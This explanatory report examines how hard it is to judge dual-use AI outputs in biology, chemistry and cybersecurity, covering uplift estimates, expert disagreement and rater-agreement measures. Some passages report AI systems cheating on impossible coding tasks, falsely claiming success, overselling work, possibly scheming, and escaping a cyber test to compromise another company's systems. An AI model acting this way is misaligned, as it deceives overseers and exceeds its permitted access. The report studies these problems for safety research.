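# Judging dual-use requests to AI: does work that needs domain experts prepare anyone to check outputs no one can check?

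## What makes an AI output easy or hard to judge?

A content policy is a company's set of rules for what its AI models should and should not produce. The rules cover many subjects, including insults, sexual material, fraud, malicious software and instructions for weapons. The model should decline requests that break them, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how they fit together. A few hard rules apply whatever a user or business customer asks for, and most of the rest are defaults that users can change. For example, a hard rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb, but a user can usually get the model to mock them for fun because the policy against abuse is only a default.

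A model can also answer in part. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to follow instructions except in certain categories, where they should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as safety allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, describes the training method. Older training taught models to judge the intent behind a request and then comply or refuse. That works badly for dual-use requests, whose answers could serve both legitimate work and serious harm, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can type the same words. The newer method scores the answer, with a penalty that grows with the severity of the harm, and the researchers report gains in both safety and helpfulness. But a person or a grading model now has to decide how harmful a given paragraph of biology is. *OpenSafeIntent*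 (2026), a test that holds the task fixed while varying the apparent intent, found that some models still changed their behaviour after a minor rewording of the prompt.

Catastrophic misalignment is a different worry, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, with disastrous results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that its researchers hope to prevent mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control. Alignment is the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Paul Christiano, who works on that problem, estimated the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%.

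People have some reason to call both kinds of work "safety". Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page describes a single safety policy with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids harassing people and making a biological agent more transmissible in the same list (the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*). "Safety" can therefore mean preventing anything from rudeness to extinction. Christiano disliked this blurring and feared that people who found chatbots too prim would turn against alignment research as a whole.

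### The usual contrast

Writers on AI risk often distinguish outputs that anyone can check from those that are hard to check. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) treats testing a system for toxic language as relatively straightforward, but not testing whether a powerful system is safe. Anyone can tell whether a reply is abusive by reading it, but reading replies will not reveal whether a system behaves well because its aims are good or because it has learned when it might get caught. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean for years because he hid his doping unusually well. He also notes that a system may behave differently once it has real power, that today's systems may be poor stand-ins for later ones, and that much more capable systems may reason in ways no human can follow.

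In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, chosen because a benchmark can show whether a fix works. One was compliance with disguised harmful requests ("jailbreaks"), for which the researchers name HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, as a benchmark. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour and received a score from public benchmarks. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers contrast these problems with work that is hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having two AI systems debate the answer or by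 breaking the work into smaller pieces.

In the open-ended audits that Chen and colleagues ran as a further check, another AI model graded each conversation from 1, for a clear refusal, to between 8 and 10, for concrete help that someone could act on. Any reader can tell a refusal from an attempt to help, but for a question about chemistry, it would take a chemist to tell real help from text that only looks technical. The auditing instructions also call for a request whose aim is clearly harmful, which excludes dual-use requests. Refusal can therefore be measured this way once someone has decided what the model should refuse.

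The other side of the contrast is also less clear-cut. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, lists scalable oversight among the areas where researchers have found ways to measure progress. This need not contradict Chen and colleagues, because researchers can score an oversight method on questions whose answers they know, but not on questions whose answers nobody knows.

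### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers more exact terms by placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. In crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, the criteria are clear, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as identifying objects in an image or deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

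Those two fuzzy examples differ greatly in how hard they are to judge. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can recognize one. Fuzziness alone is therefore not a major obstacle. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that models already do well, because human readers give a reliable signal to train on. Judging is harder in what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and where people's judgments of whether an output is correct are also "systematically flawed".

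Systematic error is worse than disagreement among experts. Suppose every judge's score misses the truth by a shared bias *b*, plus a personal error with variance σ². The average of *n* independent judges then has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. Disagreement is at least a visible sign that some judges are wrong. Judges with a common bias can agree almost perfectly and all be wrong, as most nineteenth-century physicists were about the luminiferous aether, the medium through which they thought light travelled. Bowkis and colleagues, who use this example, point out that physics recovered because experiments eventually settled the question.

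Training an AI on flawed judgements rewards whatever reviewers approve, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Ryan Greenblatt describes a mild form of this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), in which AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These cases were caught in a domain where checking is comparatively easy. They make it more plausible that undetected errors exist elsewhere, but they don't show how many.

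Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that a new AI agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean putting the agent where it could do serious damage and watching. Researchers have to use proxies such as honesty tests and judge how informative the proxies are. They also have to combine evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the 10% is instead the chance that a theory of model behavior underlying all ten is false, the chance that they are all wrong is one in ten. An assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if no paper contains a mistake other than the shared assumption.

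### Five questions about any output

Evaluability means how reliably and easily a judge can tell a good output from a bad one. It has several parts, so it helps to ask who can judge the output, whether qualified judges agree, how much time and money a judgement takes, whether anyone can ever observe the truth, and whether people can correct a mistake in time.

For medical, legal and similar advice, Anthropic requires customers to have the output reviewed by a qualified person, defined as someone with the training or experience to evaluate it in that field. But qualified people may still disagree. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is any good, so it is unclear whose judgment should define "top expert level". Cost and volume can also make outputs hard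 to judge. Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, while their agents cost about $4 an hour. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

The two remaining questions are whether the true answer is available in time and whether a mistake can be corrected. Carlsmith notes that forecasts usually have a true answer, but it isn't available when someone has to decide whether to trust the forecast. Developers can start again if an error ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but they may not get another try if there is an error in the case for releasing a dangerous model.

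The table places three outputs on these questions. The placements are illustrative, reasoned from the definitions above and not measured.

| | A slur in a reply | Advice on a failed virology experiment | An AI-written safety assessment of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can judge? | Almost any fluent reader | Virologists with the relevant laboratory experience | Researchers can check parts; perhaps nobody can judge the whole |
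| Do judges agree? | Mostly, apart from disputes over context | Only partly | Unclear, and agreement would prove little |
| What does a judgement cost? | Seconds | Scarce specialist time | Long expert work, possibly with no firm verdict |
| Can anyone observe the truth? | Yes, in the conversation | Partly, through safe stand-in experiments | Perhaps only after release |
| Can people correct a mistake in time? | Usually | Not once someone has misused the advice | Perhaps not |

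The slur is an *easily checked output*, one that an ordinary reader can judge correctly. Context matters, since a reply may quote a slur to explain it, but the reader can usually see that context. The virology advice is an *expert-checked output*, one that specialists, but not laypeople, can judge at least roughly. Even a specialist can't tell from the text alone whether the advice gives uplift, which is an increase in a person's chance of causing harm compared with the other resources they have. That depends on what the person already knows and could find elsewhere. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, is one way to learn more about who is asking.

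The safety assessment is an example of an *uncheckable output*, which no available human can judge reliably, so approval is not evidence that it is correct. Some assessments of this kind can still be checked. Leike stresses that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and expects the hard problem to arrive when they no longer can on many tasks. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about alignment research that experiments can test, and worries most about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing.

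The answers in the table don't all get worse together from left to right. The virology advice is closer to the slur in that competent judges exist for it, but it is much closer to the safety assessment in whether anyone can undo a mistake.

### The claim under examination

Some outputs covered by content policy are hard for most people to judge but not for experts, such as an answer about a virus that a virologist could check. The usual contrast between a slur, which is easy to judge, and a safety assessment, which is hard, leaves out this intermediate class. This report examines the claim that work on this class may build methods for outputs no one can check.

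Stephen Casper made a general argument of this sort in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term applications* (2022), a reply to Christiano. Casper found it hard to imagine society handling today's AI applications very well without developing tools and forms of governance that people could reuse when the stakes were higher. The examples included self-driving cars and recommender systems, and the argument did not depend on who can check which outputs.

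Bowkis and colleagues come closer. They propose experiments on "relative" hard-to-supervise tasks, which a domain expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot. The expert's verdict serves as ground truth, the answer treated as correct, so researchers can test whether an oversight method brings non-experts' judgements closer to it. Applying this to dual-use requests is an inference, since they do not suggest it. The inference looks reasonable up to a point for the virology advice, but the proposal needs experts who find the judgement easy. If virologists disagree about which answers are dangerous, the ground truth is in doubt. Even with reliable ground truth, the experiments would test a method only where someone could notice it failing.

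## What must a judge know to tell whether an answer gives real uplift?

Uplift can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

*uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other resources)*

Success here means achieving a particular harmful result. The other resources are whatever the person would have used instead, such as textbooks, a search engine or another AI model. Nobody can observe one person's first attempt both with and without the model. Randomised trials therefore compare groups, but someone reviewing a single answer has to imagine at least one of the two cases.

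### Ratios, differences and baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a 2% chance of success with other resources and a 3% chance with the model. The uplift is one percentage point, which is also a 50% increase in the chance of success. Some researchers use the ratio of the two chances, here 1.5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability.

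The ratio can make a trivial change look large. A rise in the chance of success from one in a million to ten in a million is tenfold, but it would hardly matter for most kinds of harm. The difference can also mislead, because one percentage point looks small but is a lot if many people might make the attempt or if a single success would be a catastrophe.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what share of people could synthesise a virus in a laboratory, and how that share would change if future AI systems could coach them through the work. These estimates show how far the two measures can differ. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

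| Group | People | Able now | Able with AI | Difference | Ratio | Additional people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | 30,000 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 1.8 million |

The PhDs gain the most in absolute terms, and the graduates gain the most in relative terms. The "others" gain less than one point each, but there are so many of them that they add sixty times as many capable people as the PhDs do.

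Righetti expects about three in ten million of the PhDs to try in a given year, and fewer in the other groups. Taking this and other factors into account, Righetti puts the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% today and 1.0% with AI coaching and no new safeguards. This rise of less than one percentage point corresponds to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The estimates rely heavily on judgement, and the 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to 13%.

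An answer can also make success less likely. Suppose the model in the invented example gives a confident but wrong answer, and the person wastes time and materials following it. If the chance of success falls from 2% to 1%, the uplift is minus one percentage point. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, while a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero. Models do give wrong answers of this kind, and *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) lists non-existent chemical reactions among the things they make up.

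A judge who isn't sure whether an answer is right has to average over both cases. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of success without the answer, and that a right answer would raise it to 3% while a wrong one would lower it to 1%. If the answer is 70% likely to be right, the person's overall chance with it is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 1% = 2.4%. The expected uplift is 0.4 percentage points, less than half of the 1 point that a reader who took the answer at face value would assume.

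The result also depends on the baseline, and organisations choose different ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compares its model Beam with other open-weight models, which anyone can download. If such a model already gives the person in the example a 2.9% chance, a new one that gives 3% adds only 0.1 percentage points. Ten successive releases could each add 0.1 points and look harmless by this standard, but together they would add a full point.

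Companies also need to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for relying on "material uplift" without defining "material". Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues do define it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study led by Amazon researchers. They require a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. Even a rise from 2% to 11% would not count.

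### What the judge has to estimate

A judge needs at least six estimates to arrive at the two probabilities, starting with whether the content is correct and complete. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 15 specialists rated a model's answers to questions about bacterial weapons for accuracy and completeness, among other things. Some were microbiologists, and others knew about biodefence or about covert operations by states and terrorists, because parts of an attack have little to do with biology. A layperson can catch gross errors. Before the specialists began, the project team removed a few answers in which the model had mistaken the bacterium *Brucella* for Brussels sprouts. But hardly anyone without training would notice a wrong quantity or a missing step in a fluent protocol.

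Correct information may still add nothing if it is easy to find elsewhere. A layperson can check much of this by searching, but a failed search proves little, since a specialist would know other names for a technique and where people publish it. Facts scattered over many papers are also less available than the same facts put in order. Ackerman and colleagues complain that existing tests measure almost exclusively whether a model gives the right answer, not whether it does better than traditional sources.

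Specialists consider how available information already is when they sort requests by risk. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 requests in three tiers, and reviewers had to reach consensus on each request. The top tier covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the middle tier covers dual-use research that verified scientists might need. The lowest tier covers biology questions that models should always answer, including those about commonly known information on dangerous subjects. Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary of high-risk knowledge as a gradient.

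The judge then has to work out which step of an attack the answer would serve. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, which run from choosing an agent and obtaining materials to delivering the agent and evading safeguards. A layperson could probably place a question about avoiding the police, but only someone who knows the process could tell whether an ordinary-looking question about laboratory technique belongs to several stages or to none.

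How much the help matters depends on whether that step is the bottleneck. If every stage has to succeed, the overall probability is a product,

*P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage given that the earlier ones succeeded. Take three stages with invented chances of 50%, 2% and 20%. The product is 0.2%. An answer that made the first stage certain would raise it to 0.4%, while an answer that raised the second stage from 2% to 20% would bring it to 2%. Doubling any stage doubles the product, so the formula itself doesn't favour the bottleneck. The bottleneck matters because it has the most room for improvement: a stage at 50% can only double, but a stage at 2% could rise fiftyfold.

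Anterola and colleagues conclude that even a great deal of help with information may change little while the physical stages remain very hard. But they add that people can sometimes complete a stage by any of several routes. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so a judge who considers only one route will underestimate the risk. They also say that the physical barriers are weakening as laboratory automation and biological design tools improve, so an assessment of where the bottleneck lies can go out of date. To find the bottleneck, a judge must understand the whole process. Laypeople lack that understanding, and a specialist in one stage may lack it too.

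Written instructions also leave out hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that a frontier model helped non-experts write a feasible laboratory protocol, but a trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing multistage laboratory work. People who have done such work are best placed to say what a protocol omits, since a layperson may not realise that anything is missing.

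Uplift also depends on the asker's skill. CSIS compares an actor's existing skills and resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. An expert may already know the answer and a beginner may be unable to use it, so the same answer can help someone in between more than either. Marshall and colleagues record a presumed skill level for each request, but vocabulary is weak evidence of skill and anyone can imitate it. Neither a layperson nor an expert can establish the asker's real skill from the text, but an expert can judge how much the answer would help a specified kind of person. Gupta and colleagues, for example, defined a non-expert in biology as someone who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree.

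### What an answer enables and what the asker wants

A harmful answer needs someone to misuse it. One can write the expected harm from giving an answer as

*expected harm = q × U × H*

where *q* is the chance that the asker intends harm, *U* is the uplift for such a person and *H* is the harm that a success would cause. If *U* is zero, the answer is safe to give no matter who is asking. If *U* is large, the decision depends on *q*, and no amount of biological expertise will reveal that.

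When people call a request "dangerous", they often merge the question of what the answer enables with the question of what the user intends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer could help with a vaccine or help a virus escape immunity. The rest of the conversation may suggest which use the user has in mind, but the user may have made that context up. Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere, such as checking the user's identity or employer. Only the question of what the answer enables is a problem of evaluating outputs.

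*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 relied on apparent intent. The model answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, then refused a more sinister-sounding request for the same figures. Under OpenAI's newer policy, models should consider whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, but they should still decline if the user states an intention to cause harm.

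In a test on 620 biology-related prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained under the newer approach. A reasoning model graded the answers. In a separate check on illicit behaviour, OpenAI recruited human reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and the researchers say the reviewers' ratings reflect general public perceptions of safety. Both results suggest that the newer answers look less dangerous, but they don't establish how much less help a specialist would expect them to give an attacker.

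In Reflection's tests, which cover 15 subjects from hate speech to weapons, Beam did worse on ambiguous requests than on clear ones. It answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests or asked for clarification, but only 70.8% of harmless requests in a grey area. It refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests, and 83.4% of those where the content was harmful but the intent was ambiguous or sounded benign. For harmful requests, the scoring counts any attempt at an answer as a failure, even one that withholds the dangerous details, so it measures whether a model declines and not how much its answers would help.

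A judge also has to examine the answer itself, because recognising a risky request isn't enough to find every mistake. *OpenSafeIntent* reports that models sometimes fail to see that a request calls for limits, and sometimes fail to keep to the limits while writing. The second kind of mistake can be found only by reading the answer.

### Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry

Cybersecurity is the easiest of the three fields to test, because a judge can run code instead of only reading it. Reflection gave Beam 50 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must find hidden text. A challenge counts as solved only if the model submits exactly that text, so scoring it takes no expert opinion. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge.

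Such a score is only partial evidence of uplift. Real targets have defenders, and Reflection acknowledges that better software around the model could raise the result. Cybersecurity at least has records to compare with, including vulnerability databases and breach reports. But Anterola and colleagues still had to set most of the numbers in their cyber model by judgement, and the estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage they start from has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Testing also carries risks. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

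A judge cannot tell from the code or from any test environment whether the user has authorisation. A security consultant and a criminal may run the same program against the same kind of server, and the difference is whether the server's owner agreed.

Biological experiments are slower, and testing a dangerous result directly could create the danger itself. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate at effectively zero. Researchers therefore can't count how often attackers complete a given stage, and have to ask how a hypothetical attacker would fare. Anterola and colleagues also find no agreed AI tests for the late stages, where the consequences could be greatest.

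Some biological outputs are easier to check. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents design mutations, and includes a task only if databases already contain good laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects. Researchers can then score a design without making anything. This provides ground truth only for the part of biology that laboratories have already measured. Checking a design unlike anything in the databases would still require an experiment or an expert's guess.

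In chemistry, much of the published evidence comes from knowledge tests and expert ratings. Reflection reports Beam's score on the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains that such scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the test's questions correctly, yet studies of a range of models found no significant uplift over the internet alone. The OPCW, the treaty body for chemical weapons, has also published a working group's report on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Slides from OPCW (2026) list among the group's questions what AI makes possible that was not possible before, which is close to asking about uplift.

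Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model. Specialists rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but the model's help did not meet the study's criteria for material uplift in either field. An answer can therefore read like an expert's yet add little to what a search engine offers. The criteria could have missed smaller effects, and the ratings of the plans' chances of success are forecasts because nobody carried out the plans.

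On this evidence, chemistry is closer to biology than to cybersecurity. Chemists can judge whether a described reaction is plausible, and they can test harmless relatives of a dangerous compound, but the published assessments of misuse have no measure of success as clear as a captured flag in cybersecurity. Companies often set one threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The gap between 69% and 19% is a reason to assess them separately, as Gupta and colleagues recommend.

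### Harmless requests that add up

A person can spread a harmful request over many harmless ones, so a judge who assesses each answer separately can underestimate the uplift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan requires four facts and that someone has an independent 20% chance of finding each one unaided. The chance of finding all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a model supplies one of them, the chance rises to 0.2³, or 0.8%, an uplift of 0.64 percentage points. Judging four such answers separately and adding the results would give a total uplift of 2.56 points. But a person who received all four answers would have every fact, an uplift of nearly 100 points on this part of the task.

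All four judgements are correct, since each answer gives little uplift by itself. But to judge the combined uplift, a reviewer must know what the person already knew and what else they have asked, perhaps over several weeks. A reviewer who sees one conversation can't know this, and neither can a single company if the questions went to different developers' models. This is one reason Marshall and colleagues want the industry to set consistent boundaries.

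Chemical weapons control has faced a similar difficulty with materials. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list precursors as well as finished agents, and Wybitul takes this as a sign that experts could also break dangerous knowledge into components and restrict the riskiest ones. Wybitul concedes that this won't always work, because some harmful projects may consist entirely of components that legitimate projects also need.

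## How far do qualified experts agree?

The most direct evidence on whether experts agree about dual-use risk comes from reviews of research projects, which universities and governments carried out long before AI chatbots existed. The US government uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science work that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how consistently people judge such work.

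### Four projects, many reviewers

Greene and colleagues condensed the safety forms of four real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms, into packets of four to eight pages each. The reviewers were 18 people with experience assessing such risks and 49 recent iGEM students. Each project had 8 to 11 expert reviewers and 27 to 30 student reviewers. After working through questions adapted from US government guidance, the reviewers rated each project's overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also said which of eight strategies they recommended, from more training to stopping the project.

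On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. Across all projects, the experts' average rating was 2.32 and the students' was 2.93. The largest gap was on a project about psilocybin, the compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, which experts rated 1.80 and students 3.50. The experts may have expected less from these projects because they had seen promising projects fail more often. But their ratings showed no sign of varying less than the students', although with so few experts the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

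Greene and colleagues also asked what percentage of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100% and varied more than the students', though the averages were close, at 46% for experts and 48% for students. Both groups reported about the same confidence in their ratings, so confidence would be a poor way to identify experienced reviewers.

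Two randomly chosen experts who had reviewed the same project agreed on about five of the eight strategies (60%). They agreed 81% of the time about modifying or stopping a project, and 53% of the time about the milder strategies. Two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree half the time, so 53% is barely better than chance. Agreement of about 81% can also arise by chance, because two people who each reject an option nine times out of ten for unrelated reasons will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

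US policy requires institutions to review dual-use research in groups of at least five, but in a group of five, whether anyone argues for stopping a project could depend on who was chosen. Two of the eight experts who reviewed a project called "Insect vectors" would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts would do the same, the chance that five chosen at random include none of them is 0.75⁵, or 24%. The same calculation gives 51% for the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped.

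The study probably overstates how much real reviews differ. Greene and colleagues collected the data in 2021 from volunteers who worked alone, whereas a panel can pool its knowledge and question the researchers. iGEM bans the most dangerous work, and the four projects had all raised some concern, so none was likely to be obviously safe or dangerous. None involved the agents, toxins or types of experiment on the official US lists, so no institution would have had to review them. On the other hand, Greene and colleagues merged four possible answers about each strategy into two, which may have hidden some disagreement. The results describe borderline cases, where a company would most need an expert's opinion, better than typical ones.

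### A panel that did deliberate

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, faced a borderline case in late 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each submitted a paper on mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board saw the value of knowing that the virus could adapt to mammals, but feared that others could use the details to recreate the mutated virus, so it recommended publishing the papers without them. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) lists the risk of an accidental release as another reason.

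In February 2012 a panel of other experts, convened by the World Health Organization, disagreed and supported full publication, according to MDedge's *U.S. Biosecurity Board Synchs with WHO on H5N1 Flu Papers*. The two teams then revised their papers, and the US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider them, along with unpublished data and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. The US health secretary had accepted the recommendations by 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

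Both the papers and the evidence had changed by the time of the reversal, so it doesn't show that experts change their minds about the same evidence. The 12–6 split is more informative, since all 18 members had the same manuscript and had spent two days discussing it. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the data were "not immediately enabling". The minority thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling".

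The members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the papers to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Most of these disagreements were about facts, and discussion among well-informed people didn't settle them. If five of the 18 members had been picked at random to decide by majority vote, there is about an 18% chance they would have voted against publishing Fouchier's results.

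### Experts and forecasters

Asking people for probabilities makes it easier to see where they disagree. For the bioterrorism estimates described earlier, Righetti recruited six subject experts, chosen partly for their differing views, and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting credentials. For every input to the model, each participant gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

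In several cases the ranges of two participants did not overlap, so at least one of them missed the true value. But the middle estimates of the two groups were close to each other and to Righetti's. The participants' median for the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was 0.1% today and 0.6% with AI coaching, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. The uncertainty within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups, and it grew as the questions required more assumptions. The typical range for the number of capable people spanned a factor of about ten, while the range for expected deaths spanned a factor of about a thousand.

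The similar medians are weak evidence that the estimates are right, because participants read Righetti's reasoning and estimates in a draft before giving their own, and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's responses. Righetti therefore compares the results with a larger survey whose respondents had not seen the estimates. Its medians were somewhat higher, at about 0.3% today and 2% in the most similar AI scenario, perhaps partly because it also counted laboratory accidents. The similar results make it less likely that the draft alone produced the agreement, though both groups could still share a mistaken assumption.

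The participants' comments show that there was little evidence to settle some of the inputs. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely than others to become terrorists, and two argued the opposite. One did not expect an AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought AI might matter even more than others believed.

### How to measure agreement

To compare studies, researchers need a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. One of the most common is Krippendorff's alpha:

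*α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ*

Here *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to biology requests, gives 0.667 as the recommended minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

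The table shows invented ratings, from 1 to 5, of how dangerous four answers are. Squaring the differences makes a gap of two points count four times as much as a gap of one.

| Answer | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The average squared difference between the two reviewers is 6/4, or 1.5. Across all 28 pairs of the eight ratings, the average squared difference is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625, slightly below the recommended minimum.

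Removing answer A, which both reviewers found harmless, raises the observed disagreement to 2, lowers the expected disagreement to 1.33, and drops alpha to −0.5, although neither reviewer has changed a rating. The same two people can look fairly reliable on a set that includes obvious cases and very unreliable on a set of borderline ones. A company therefore can't judge from a single alpha how far to trust its experts unless it also knows how varied the rated items were.

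Two other measures are common. Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance and compares two raters at a time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between the raters or random error.

### Agreement about AI answers

Few published studies measure whether experts agree about AI answers in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and those that do use only a few raters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, report some of the highest agreement. They asked three specialists in chemical and biological safety to score 50 conversations for how well a model resisted harmful requests, and 50 answers for how usable their harmful content was. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.80 for the conversations and 0.82 for the answers.

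One of the three experts consistently scored the 50 answers lower than the others did, and their average scores were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100. If a company blocked every answer that scored above 40, a typical answer would be blocked under two of the experts' scores but allowed under the third's. Experts can therefore mostly agree on which answers are worse but disagree on which ones to block.

Agreement was lower in *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cyber risks, where three annotators rated 430 items with an alpha of 0.615. Any two annotators gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and were within one band 86.8% of the time. An error of one band matters only at the boundary of the allowed range, where it reverses the decision.

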